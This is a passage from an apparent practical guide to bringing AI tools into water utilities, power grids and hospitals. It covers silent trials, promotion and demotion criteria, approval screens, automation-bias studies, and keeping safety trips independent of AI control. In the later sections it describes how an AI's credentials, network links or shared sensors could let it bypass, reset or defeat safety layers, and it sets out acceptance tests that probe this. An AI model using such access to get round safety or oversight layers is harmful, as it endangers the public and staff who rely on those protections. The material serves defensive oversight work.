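A hospital could do something similar in its test system by delaying laboratory results or attaching one to the wrong fictitious patient. Utilities and hospitals shouldn't run these tests on working pumps or in real patients' records.

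Fault injection is especially good for checking whether a tool withholds an answer when it should. COMPOSER, the sepsis prediction model described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), is designed to label a case "indeterminate" if the data is incomplete or the patient is too unlike those it was trained on. A pump tool that reports "healthy" when its sensor is unplugged should fail the test, even if its other results are excellent.

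However, the team can only inject faults that someone has thought of. The simulator may also be wrong about extreme conditions, particularly if engineers built it from data from normal operations. A thousand simulated floods aren't a thousand independent cases, because they share the same assumptions, and one mistake in the simulator could make them all misleading. A simulator also can't show what tired operators will do at 4 a.m. The team can help check the simulated emergencies by replaying records of real ones, including records from other utilities willing to share them.

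The practical response is to limit the tool's authority to the conditions the team has tested. If the trial covered only mains power and at least 30 pumps in service, staff should return to the fallback when the plant switches to its generator. They lose the tool's help in the flood, but they had no good reason to trust it in conditions the trial didn't cover.

### Sample promotion criteria

Promotion criteria are written conditions that a tool must meet before it gets more authority, paired with conditions for taking authority away. The team should agree on them before the trial starts because, after a year of work, people may be tempted to excuse a bad result.

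The example below covers moving the town's pump tool from the silent trial to the recommendation stage, where it would propose inspections for a supervisor to approve. The tool monitors 40 pumps. All the numbers are invented, and another operator would need to choose its own.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Duration | 12 months of silent trial on one locked version |
| Seasons | The trial includes peak summer demand, at least two weeks of freezing weather and the spring change in river water |
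| Missed failures | The tool misses no more than 3 of 30 failures, 6 from the trial and 24 from old records that the vendor never used for training |
| False warnings | An average of no more than 4 a month across all pumps |
| Subgroups | The team reports well pumps, booster pumps and each sensor type separately; any group with fewer than 5 failures stays in the silent trial |
| Injected faults | The tool gives "no result" in every test with a missing or frozen sensor |
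| Fallback | Routine inspections continue at the same intervals |
| Approver | The head of water operations signs; the vendor and the project leader can't |

The tool missed three of 30 failures, or 10%, but with so few failures the true miss rate could be as high as 24%. That would be far too high if the tool were the only protection, but it is acceptable here because mechanics still inspect the pumps, which is why the conditions include this fallback.

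Subgroups matter because a tool can do well overall and badly in one group. If it catches 26 of 27 failures in booster pumps but only 1 of 3 in well pumps, it passes the overall test while missing most well-pump failures. For hospital tools, the groups should include age, sex, race and ethnicity. Wong and colleagues checked all four and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. They didn't compare emergency departments, ordinary wards and intensive care, where they suspect accuracy differs, so a hospital should make that comparison itself.

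The table has no condition on money saved or downtime avoided. CISA and its partners count 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs as success in their fictional generator case. A silent trial can't measure either, because nobody repairs anything on the tool's advice. Those targets belong in the criteria for the next promotion, after mechanics have been acting on the warnings for a while.

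### When to take authority away

A tool that deserved its promotion can stop deserving it, so the operator also needs the thresholds that CISA and its partners recommend for returning to non-AI systems. For the pump tool, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | Sign | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | More than 10 warnings in a month, or none for two months | All pumps return to the silent trial while the team looks for the cause |
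| Missing inputs | More than 5% of a pump's readings missing in a day, or a reading frozen for an hour | The tool makes no recommendations for that pump until the data is back |
| Changed equipment | A new pump, motor or sensor, or a changed controller setting | That pump returns to the silent trial for three months |
| Vendor's model update | A new version number in the log | The new version repeats the recorded-data and test-bench steps, then runs silently |

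Drift is the hardest of these to notice. The agencies give statistical process control as an example of a way to monitor for it. This method uses past results to estimate how much a number should vary by chance. If the pump tool averaged four warnings a month during its trial, it would rarely give more than ten in a month by chance. Getting no warnings can also be a sign of trouble, since two such months in a row would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times.

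Acting on a tool's warnings also makes its accuracy harder to measure. When a mechanic replaces a bearing before it fails, the records show a warning and no failure, which looks like a false alarm. Someone should therefore examine every bearing the mechanics remove.

Hospitals can have the opposite problem. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt staff to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the model look more accurate, though sepsis rates stayed about the same after hospitals introduced the model.

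*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering retesting after changes to prompts, instructions, knowledge sources, interfaces or permissions, as well as after model updates. For a small change, replaying the recorded failures may be enough. A new model needs another silent trial. If the vendor allows both versions to run at once, the town can run this trial while the old version continues to make recommendations.

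The four health systems in the 2026 study instead switched their alerts to Epic's version 2 and kept version 1 running silently for comparison. Wong and colleagues say that testing both versions silently would have been ideal but wasn't feasible because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care. If its mechanics keep inspecting the pumps, the town can avoid this dependence and silence the tool for as long as a proper retest takes.

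## Recommendations that staff must approve

In the recommendation stage, which follows the silent trial, the person who approves each action becomes the main safeguard against the tool's mistakes. Experiments show that people often approve bad advice, so the organisation has to design the approval step as carefully as the tool.

### What the approver needs to see

Suppose the town's pump tool has done well at proposing inspections, and the town now lets it propose switching from a failing pump to its standby. The operator should see five things on one screen. The readings in this example are invented.

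| On the screen | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Stop pump 7 and start pump 8 | The tool has picked the wrong pump, or the standby is out for repair |
| Supporting readings | Vibration has doubled in three days; latest reading two minutes old | The data is stale, or a sudden jump points to a loose sensor |
| Independent reading | A temperature probe the tool doesn't use shows the bearing 15 °C above normal | The vibration sensor is faulty |
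| Expected effect | Pressure dips for a minute, and there is no spare until pump 7 is repaired | This is a bad moment to switch, for instance during a large fire |
| How to undo it | Restart pump 7, which should run for a few more hours | The action is harder to reverse than it looks |

The easiest safeguard to leave out is an independent reading that staff can check a recommendation against. It has to come from another source, because a second display of the same pump vibration figure adds no information. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as temperature probes and voltage readings, or against their own senses. For example, a mechanic can listen to the pump, and a nurse can count a patient's breaths again.

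Adam Stein, who works on nuclear energy at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, argues that review gradually weakens when reviewers routinely see the AI's output before forming their own judgement. For a dangerous action such as changing a chlorine dose, the screen could show the readings and reveal the AI's recommendation only after the operator has entered what they would do. This takes longer, so it would be excessive for a routine inspection. Stein also warns that people fail to act when the system gives no prompt. An approval screen can't prevent that, so ordinary rounds and alarms have to continue.

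TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a tool called GridOptions that shows operators several ways to relieve an overloaded line, with evidence for and against each, instead of asking them to approve or reject a single recommendation. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who use it. They found the tool easy to use and had moderate trust in it, but the test included no poor suggestions, so nobody knows yet whether the design helps operators catch them.

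Rejecting a recommendation should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI output and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A form that requires a written reason only for rejections would push operators towards approval.

The buttons also need to look different from each other. In a simulated chemical plant, a participant trying to close a window triggered an emergency shutdown because both buttons were blue (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*).

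### When nobody answers

The software should never treat silence as approval. If nobody answers, the recommendation expires and the existing control loop keeps running. Recommendations need to expire because the readings behind them soon go out of date. The software should also check the conditions again just before it carries out an approved action. Otherwise, it could stop pump 7 after a mechanic has taken pump 8 apart.

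For the pumps, the town might send an unanswered recommendation to a second operator after 10 minutes and let it expire after 30. A delay is more dangerous on a hospital ward, so an unanswered warning about a deteriorating patient should go to the nurse in charge within a few minutes, and then to the rapid response team. If half an hour's delay could destroy a pump or injure someone, the temperature switch on the motor has to act without waiting for approval.

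Preparation can shorten the time staff need to approve a recommendation. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed TenneT's operators in two sessions. The operators have time to compare plans a day ahead, when forecasts are uncertain, but must act fast in real time, when they know what the problem is. The researchers propose that in real time the operator should first narrow the problem, for instance to one region, so that the software can find a plan within five minutes. They have not yet tested this design, but an operator who studied the options the day before should need less time to judge the final one.

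### Half a shift of approvals

If a tool in a larger control room makes 120 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all will take six hours. That leaves the operator half the shift to watch the plant, answer the telephone and take breaks.

The estimate of three minutes per recommendation should come from measurement. The team can time several operators as they check recorded cases, then add time for interruptions. If each check takes five minutes, the same 120 recommendations take ten hours.

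An average also understates the workload in the busiest hour. If 40 of the 120 recommendations arrive in the first hour of a storm, checking them takes two hours. At the end of the first hour, 20 are still waiting, and the operator will be tempted to approve them all at once.

There are several ways to reduce the load. The table starts from the same 120 recommendations, and all its figures are invented.

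| Remedy | Example | Checking time per shift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer recommendations | Cover only equipment whose failure would interrupt service, leaving 60 | 3 hours | Staff get no help with the rest |
| Grouping | Combine the 120 into 40 groups with a shared cause, at five minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | One click can approve several mistakes |
| Higher threshold | Drop the 50 the tool is least sure of, leaving 70 | 3 hours 30 minutes | If 3 of the 50 were real faults, ordinary checks have to catch them |
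| More staff | Put a second approver on every shift | 3 hours each | More than four extra full-time jobs |

Staffing one extra post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before accounting for holidays and sick leave.

Reducing the number of recommendations is usually the best first step, since it costs little and leaves time to check the rest properly. The utility can also limit the time spent on approvals. If the limit is a quarter of a 12-hour shift, the operator can handle 60 recommendations at three minutes each. Beyond that, the tool should hold back the least important ones and log them. Without a limit, the operator will have to check each one less carefully.

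### How readily people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and a tool that was wrong 30% of the time should have failed its silent trial, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital. They do show that experience only partly protects radiologists against automation bias.

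Training is also only a partial defence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

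*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller problem when 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved accuracy overall, but the experts abandoned a correct first estimate for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. An approver with 20 recommendations waiting may therefore make worse mistakes, even if not more of them.

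Other researchers have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between notes by physicians who received a chatbot's assessment beforehand and notes by physicians who didn't. The physicians were probably not just copying the chatbot, but a hospital can't tell from this result how many dangerous errors they would catch.

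People can also rely on AI too little. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulator study by Amazu and colleagues in which 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in four groups of 23. One group had AI support. Many in that group preferred the written procedures on the screen, and several didn't notice the AI's suggestions at first. When the procedures and the AI seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI. A recommendation should therefore cite the procedure it follows or state clearly where it departs from the procedure.

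There is little evidence from working control rooms. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tried out their method for studying grid operators on a single pilot participant in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, acknowledges that much of its human-factors guidance rests on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence. Percentages from radiology may not apply to a utility's operators, so the utility needs to run its own tests.

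### Do explanations help?

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations keep staff from relying too much on automated recommendations. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. CISA and its partners encourage operators to ask for explanations but call it an open question whether current techniques are adequate for operational technology.

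A separate check looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 physicians trained in AI, who reviewed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

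The trial can't show which of the two additions helped, and the true benefit could be quite small. Other language models may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, so a temperature probe, which measures the bearing directly, gives a pump operator a better check than a second model.

### How weak approval shows in the logs

For each recommendation, the log should record what the tool proposed, when the operator opened the evidence, what they decided and when, and what happened afterwards. CISA and its partners want the log to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell which of them proposed an action.

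If operators approve nearly every recommendation, that is a warning sign unless the tool is nearly always right. For example, if an auditor finds that 90 of 100 recommendations were correct but operators approved 99, they approved at least nine wrong ones.

If a proper check takes three minutes and operators approve half the recommendations in less than ten seconds, they probably aren't reading the evidence. There may be an innocent reason, such as an operator having watched the pump concerned all morning, so a supervisor should ask before drawing conclusions. A burst of approvals just before the end of a shift is harder to excuse.

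The most direct test of the approval step is to plant a few recommendations that a careful approver ought to reject. If staff reject none of them, the step is not working.

### Planting errors without endangering anyone

In the trials with ChatGPT, researchers planted errors in written cases, so no patient was at risk. A hospital or utility should also run its first tests away from live work, using recorded data on a copy of the approval screen. The drawback is that people check more carefully when they know they are being tested.

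A utility that wants a more realistic result can then mix a few planted errors into the recommendations in its control room, with these precautions:

- A separate program creates the planted recommendation, and its "approve" button only writes to a log. An engineer confirms on a test system that it can't send a command to equipment.
- The evidence on the screen reveals the error. For example, the tool reports rising vibration in a pump that has been off since yesterday.
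- The shift supervisor knows the schedule and can cancel a check. Nobody runs one during a storm, an equipment fault or a staff shortage.
- The screen announces the test as soon as the operator decides, or after a few minutes without an answer, so that nobody sends out a mechanic because of it.
- Staff know that the checks take place, and managers don't use individual results for discipline.

Hospitals shouldn't plant errors on working wards. Even a harmless false alert takes a nurse away from a real patient, and a false entry could remain in someone's record. Hospitals can use fictitious patients in a training room instead.

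Planting a few errors among the recommendations can reveal a serious problem with staff approval. Operators who normally catch half of such errors would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so five straight misses suggest that they normally catch fewer than half. Showing that approval works takes many more planted errors. Even if operators catch 20 out of 20, their true miss rate could be as high as 14%.

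After a bad result, the team should look first at the number of recommendations and the layout of the screen. More training may help, but the physicians in Pakistan had already received 20 hours. If the next round is no better, the team should return the tool to the silent trial.

### Should a person approve everything?

Some policymakers want a person to approve every operational action. The original version of California's stalled SB 833 would have required this, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called human oversight a common-sense safeguard in *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. McNerney introduced another bill, SB 1011, in February 2026. According to *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026), the bill would require a human in the loop for high-risk AI decisions at electricity and gas utilities, which is a narrower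 and more workable requirement.

CISA and its partners also want operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. The best argument for requiring approval is that staff have information the tool lacks. For example, an operator may have just heard on the radio that a crew is working on the line the tool recommends switching on.

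The opposing view is that an overloaded approver adds delay and little safety. Suppose that 5 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that an operator with enough time catches four of them but a rushed operator catches only one. The 95 good recommendations still have to wait for the rushed operator's approval.

A person can also make the result worse by overruling good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. But the model was given cases that someone had already written up, whereas a doctor on a ward has to find out what is wrong by talking to and examining the patient.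 The trial is a reason to doubt that adding a person always improves a decision, but it doesn't show that hospitals can leave the person out.

Both sides are right about different kinds of action:

| Condition | Favours approving each action | Favours approving limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | Long enough for a proper check | Seconds, as in some cyberattacks |
| Reversibility | Hard to undo | Easy to undo |
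| Number of actions | Few enough to check one by one | Hundreds a day |
| Approver's knowledge | Knows things the tool doesn't | Sees only the same data |
| Tool's record | Short or uneven | Long, in the same conditions |

Many tasks fall between the two columns. Chlorine dosing needs frequent small adjustments, but a serious error can't be undone. The ordinary control loop can keep making these adjustments, and a chemist can approve any change to its target. Koster and colleagues propose something similar for the grid. Operators would approve a set of plans hours ahead, and the software would alert them if conditions moved outside the plans' limits.

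If staff don't have time to check a dangerous action properly, the hospital or utility should stop the tool from proposing that action until enough staff are available to check it, rather than let the tool act alone.

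## Keeping safety systems independent of the AI

A busy operator may approve a bad recommendation, and a tool that acts alone needs no approval. The remaining protection is equipment that forces a safe state whatever the AI or the operator has done, such as the temperature switch that stops the town's pump when it overheats. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a system as independent if it can act alone, without relying on other protections, control systems or shared utilities. Connecting an AI can remove that independence even if nobody touches the safety equipment, so the hospital or utility should check that the equipment is still independent before giving the AI any control.

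### Eight things to keep separate

The chlorine tool is the most dangerous of the invented town's six candidates. In this example, it is allowed to set the dose through the plant's ordinary controller. The plant also has a trip, which automatically stops the dosing pump and the outgoing water if the chlorine level goes too high or too low. A storage tank keeps the town supplied during the shutdown. The table shows what the trip shouldn't share with the tool or the controller.

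| Keep separate | What can happen if they share it | A separate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A dirty chlorine probe reads low, so the AI raises the dose and the trip sees nothing wrong | A second probe, of a different type, for the trip alone |
| Logic | One crashed controller stops both the dosing control and the trip | A relay or a small safety controller for the trip |
| Actuators | The pump's motor drive sticks at full speed and ignores every stop command | A switch that cuts power to the drive |
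| Power supply | One blown fuse disables the controller and the trip together | A separate supply, with a trip that stops the process if it loses power |
| Network | Heavy traffic from the AI delays the trip's signal | Dedicated wires from the probe to the trip and from the trip to the pump |
| Credentials | The AI's login also opens the trip's settings | No account for the AI on the safety equipment |
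| Engineering workstation (the computer that programs the controllers) | One infected laptop can reprogram both systems | A second laptop, locked away when nobody is using it |
| Authority to change settings | Someone on the AI project raises the trip point to stop annoying shutdowns | Written approval from a person outside the project, and a physical key |

Duplicate equipment isn't always independent. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the US committee on these standards since 1994, gives the example of two flow sensors with separate connections to the same pipe. Both connections can clog at the same time for the same reason. Similarly, two chlorine probes on one sample line will both measure stale water if the line blocks.

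The last three rows are easy to overlook because they involve no pipes or wires. The first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for process plants (IEC, 2003) required key locks or passwords on bypass switches and an operator screen that can't alter the safety software. It also required protection against remote changes for sensors with built-in computers, unless a safety review justified an exception. Remote changes matter because a tool that can recalibrate the trip's probe could disable the trip without logging in to it.

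The AI may still need the safety system's status so that it doesn't try to restart a pump that has just tripped. It can read a copy of that status, but it shouldn't be able to reset the trip. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is adequate justification, and letting an AI reset them would have much the same effect.

### Interlocks, relays and dose limits

Water plants often have an interlock that stops a chemical pump when the water stops flowing. Without it, the pump would fill a still pipe with concentrated chemical, which would reach customers when the flow returned. This interlock needs its own flow switch because a stuck flow meter could give both the AI and the controller a false reading. In a storage tank, one float switch stops the filling pump before the tank overflows, and another stops the outgoing pump before it runs dry. An AI that schedules pumping for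 cheap electricity may run the tank closer to both limits, which would make the float switches trip more often.

On the power grid, a protective relay needs its own measurement of the current and a battery to open the breaker, since the fault may cut the substation's normal supply. Automatic load shedding protects a much larger area. When demand exceeds generation, the grid's frequency falls, and relays disconnect blocks of customers as it drops to set levels, before the whole system collapses. An AI that reroutes power could undermine this protection without changing any relay settings. If it has already moved most customers off a feeder, disconnecting that feeder will barely reduce demand. The utility therefore has to keep the AI out of the relay settings and also set a minimum load for the feeders that load shedding relies on.

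A hospital's emergency power depends on a transfer switch that detects a mains failure, starts the generator and moves critical circuits to it. An energy-saving tool may read the generator's fuel level but shouldn't be able to delay its start. Pressure switches in the oxygen pipes should sound the medical-gas alarms directly, so that the alarms still work if the building-management computer crashes. Someone still has to respond, and HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training.

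Infusion pumps check each dose against a library of drug limits, which many hospitals update over the network. A tool that recommends doses should not have permission to edit this library, or it could set both the dose and its limit.

### How much each layer counts

Two international standards show how to calculate how much these protections help. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants such as refineries. HSE's *Functional safety* lists further versions for machinery and nuclear power. Relays and infusion pumps have their own technical rules, but the calculation for layered protections is the same.

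IEC 61511 describes a plant's protections as concentric layers. The innermost layer is ordinary control and the operators who watch it. The layers around it prevent accidents and include relief valves, alarms that call for a specific action, and safety instrumented systems. The outer layers, such as water sprays and the town's fire brigade, limit the damage from an accident.

A layer's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. A layer that fails one time in 10 lets through a tenth of the dangerous events that reach it, so it reduces the risk tenfold. The standards divide safety systems into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 systems fail between one time in 10 and one in 100, level 2 systems between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and so on.

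These probabilities depend heavily on how often the plant tests the equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trip develops a hidden fault once every 100 years on average. If the plant tests it every year, a fault stays hidden for about six months on average, so the trip is out of action for half a year in every 100 and has a one in 200 chance of failing when needed. If the plant tests it only once a decade, that chance rises to about one in 20.

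Protections in the ordinary control system get much less credit for reducing risk. Marszal explains that IEC 61511 lets a plant claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for such a protection, and only if the plant documents and tests it. If a control system failure starts the trouble, only one further protection in the same system can count. A backup controller doesn't count as independent because it shares parts and software with the main one and takes over only if something detects the main one's failure.

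An AI that sends commands through the control system should be treated as part of that system. If the chlorine tool commands a bad dose, the town can count either the controller's dose limit or an alarm on the operator's screen as a safeguard, but not both. Adding a second AI to the same controller to watch the first wouldn't justify claiming another tenfold reduction in risk.

### What one shared fault does to the risk

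Suppose, with invented figures, that the chlorine tool issues one dangerous command a year. The controller's dose limit fails to stop it one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in 200. If the failures are independent, the expected number of accidents is:

1 × 1/10 × 1/200 = 0.0005 a year

That is one accident every 2,000 years. Now suppose that 5% of the bad commands come with a shared fault that defeats both layers. For example, the AI, the dose limit and the trip might all use the dirty probe, so that the same false reading causes the bad command and hides it. The calculation then has two parts:

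- Shared fault: 0.05 bad commands a year, all of which cause an accident
- No shared fault: 0.95 × 1/10 × 1/200 = about 0.0005 accidents a year

The total is about 0.05 accidents a year, or one every 20 years. A fault that accompanies only one bad command in 20 therefore makes accidents at the plant a hundred times more frequent.

The table compares some ways to spend money on the problem.

| Change | Accidents a year |
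|---|---|
| Leave the 5% shared fault in place | 0.05 |
| Make the trip ten times more reliable | 0.05 |
| Halve the number of bad commands | 0.025 |
| Reduce the shared fault from 5% to 0.5% | 0.0055 |
| Remove the shared fault | 0.0005 |

A more reliable trip makes almost no difference because it still misses the shared fault. Giving the trip its own probe would probably cost less and help far more.

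Few utilities will have the data to tell whether their own figure is 5% or 0.5%. IEC 61511 requires an assessment of shared causes, but a qualitative one is generally enough. An engineer can go through the eight rows of the first table and look for any single fault that could both cause a bad command and defeat the protections against it. Each fault found this way needs fixing, whatever its exact probability.

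### How separate is separate enough?

Complete separation is becoming less common. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, describes four types of design:

- Air-gapped: the control and safety systems have no connection and often come from different suppliers.
- Interfaced: a simple data link connects the two controllers.
- Integrated: the controllers are separate but share a network, and sometimes an engineering workstation.
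- Common: one controller runs both the control and the safety functions.

The association found that integrated designs were becoming more widespread and that "common" designs were still rare. It expects all four types to be independently certified to IEC 61508, so a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether an AI on the control network can reach the safety functions, and has to trace the connections to find out.

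Integrated designs have practical benefits, such as fewer kinds of equipment to maintain, and the association accepts that even a common controller may sometimes have advantages. It also warns that integration increases cyber risk and that one person or team could engineer both systems. It prefers separate designers, documents and test procedures.

One reason to keep control and safety systems separate is that plants change their control software far more often than their safety software, and separation lets them do this without disturbing the safety functions. This matters especially for AI. If a vendor updates its model every few months, a plant that runs control and safety on the same controller may have to keep checking that the safety functions still work.

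An AI is therefore easiest to add in an air-gapped or interfaced plant. In an integrated plant, the utility should first put a firewall around the safety system and give that system a separate workstation. In a plant with a common controller, the utility should add an independent trip for the worst hazards before letting an AI write to that controller. In a small plant, a float switch and a relay may be enough for this trip.

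### Getting data out without letting commands in

Most tools that predict or recommend need only plant readings, so they can work with the outbound-only connections that CISA and its partners prefer. The agencies also accept a broker, an intermediate server that holds the data the AI needs. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area whose contents the operator can audit.

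For the town's pump tool, a server in the plant could copy vibration readings every minute to a second server in a buffer zone between the plant and office networks. The tool would read the copy. An intruder who took over the tool could see old vibration readings and produce false advice, but would have no route to the pumps.

A firewall can restrict data to flowing one way, from the plant to the AI tool, but an administrator might later change its rules by mistake. A data diode enforces the restriction in hardware. One design has a transmitter on the plant side, a receiver on the other and no return path. Because the receiving side can't request missing data, the sender may have to repeat transmissions, and the tool should reject readings that are too old. A diode also blocks remote support through the same link, which the vendor may object to.

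A tool with authority to act should be able to send commands only to the control system, which can check each one against fixed limits. The connection should have no onward route to the safety system.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which it wrote with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, gives further advice on these connections. Zero trust means checking every user and device on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside. The guide is mainly for federal agencies, but any organisation can use it, and much of it applies directly to AI tools:

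- Separate the control systems from the safety systems, as well as the plant from the office.
- Don't let the plant's login system trust the office's. An AI with an office account then can't use it to enter the plant.
- Require a second proof of identity before anyone changes the logic of a critical system. Physical access, such as having to be in the room, is a common choice.
- Make each part of the network able to run its critical functions without outside connections. A cloud AI can then disappear without taking the process with it.
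- Keep a tested way for staff to get in during an emergency, because a security control that locks out the operator can itself cause an accident.

The agencies also warn against relying on isolation alone, since people can bridge an air gap with a USB stick or a badly configured switch. They suggest that if an operator finds an intruder on the safety network, shutting down may limit the harm to financial losses. That is good advice for a refinery, but a hospital can't shut off its oxygen supply, so it needs another source ready before it isolates the system.

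### The lesson of Triton

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. The plant relied on these controllers to start an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The US government has attributed the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

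The plant had separate safety controllers, but Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the plant had connected them to its operations network, against standard practice. The controller's key switch was also in "program mode" during the attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key and store it securely, and to show an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in that mode. It also warned against connecting a laptop from any other network to the safety network without cleaning the laptop first.

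Triton was a deliberate attack, but someone installing an AI tool could create the same weaknesses by accident. An integrator might connect the safety controller to the plant network so the tool can use its readings, and a technician might then leave the controller's key in program mode throughout a three-month setup. Separate hardware gives little protection if the controller is reachable over the network and its key is in program mode.

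### An acceptance test

Network diagrams show the intended design, so the operator should also test the separation, away from the working plant. For the chlorine tool, the town could build a test rig from a spare controller, a trip of the same type as the plant's and a small pump moving plain water, with signal generators in place of the probes. Someone who didn't install the tool should run the test.

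1. Disconnect the AI halfway through a change of dose. The controller should return to its normal setting, and the trip should still stop the pump when the tester simulates too much chlorine.
2. Use the AI's account to send the controller implausible commands, such as ten times the maximum dose, a negative dose, a dose in the wrong units and a start and stop every second. The controller should reject them all.
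3. Turn off the controller's own checks and send the excessive dose again. The pump should speed up, the simulated chlorine reading should rise and the trip should stop the pump.
4. Freeze the controller's probe at a low reading and raise the reading on the trip's probe. The trip should still act.
5. Cut the power to the AI, the controller and the trip, one at a time. The pump should stop when the trip loses power.
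6. Log in as the AI and try to change the trip point, bypass the trip and reset it. Every attempt should fail and leave a record.

The third step is easy to leave out. If the controller rejects every bad command, the tester doesn't learn whether the safety trip behind it works. Testers have to expose each layer to the hazard with the layers in front of it disabled, which is also why they should run this test on a rig.

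The tester should also time each action, because a trip that takes five minutes is useless if the water reaches the first customer in three. The town should require every protection to pass, since an average score could hide one that failed. If anything fails, the AI gets no control until someone has fixed the cause and repeated the whole test.

Power utilities and hospitals can use the same approach with different equipment. A power utility can feed simulated fault currents into a spare relay while the AI's account tries to close the breaker. A hospital can run an infusion pump into a measuring cylinder and have the tool request a dose above the limit. The hospital can also test the transfer switch during a scheduled generator test, with the energy-saving tool disconnected. Some protections, including protective relays, need power to act, so the tester should check that the battery takes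 over and that an alarm sounds if the battery fails.

A test rig can't show that the real plant is wired the same way, so the town should finish with an ordinary test of each protection at the plant during a planned shutdown. It should repeat the rig test whenever the AI gets a new permission or someone changes the network or the safety equipment.

### Will better models make separation unnecessary?

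It is reasonable to ask whether a good enough AI model would let the town do without separate safety equipment. Models are improving quickly, and the equipment costs money to buy and test. It also causes needless shutdowns, because a harmless spike in a reading can trigger a fixed rule just as a real emergency would.

Better models reduce risk, but in the earlier example, separating the safety layers reduces it more. If a new model issues a tenth as many bad commands but the 5% shared fault remains, the town can expect about 0.005 accidents a year. With the old model and properly separate layers, the figure was 0.0005, ten times lower. Using the new model with separate layers would reduce the risk tenfold again, so the town has no reason to choose only one.

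It would also be hard to prove that the new model is that good. By the 3/*n* rule for clean records, showing that a model issues fewer than one dangerous command every ten years takes about 30 years of operation without one. Several plants could accumulate those years sooner by pooling their records, but only if they ran the same version in similar conditions, and the vendor would probably replace that version long before then. HSE's guidance sets a similar limit on ordinary control systems. Anyone who relies on a control system to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) has to treat it as a safety system and meet the stricter requirements.

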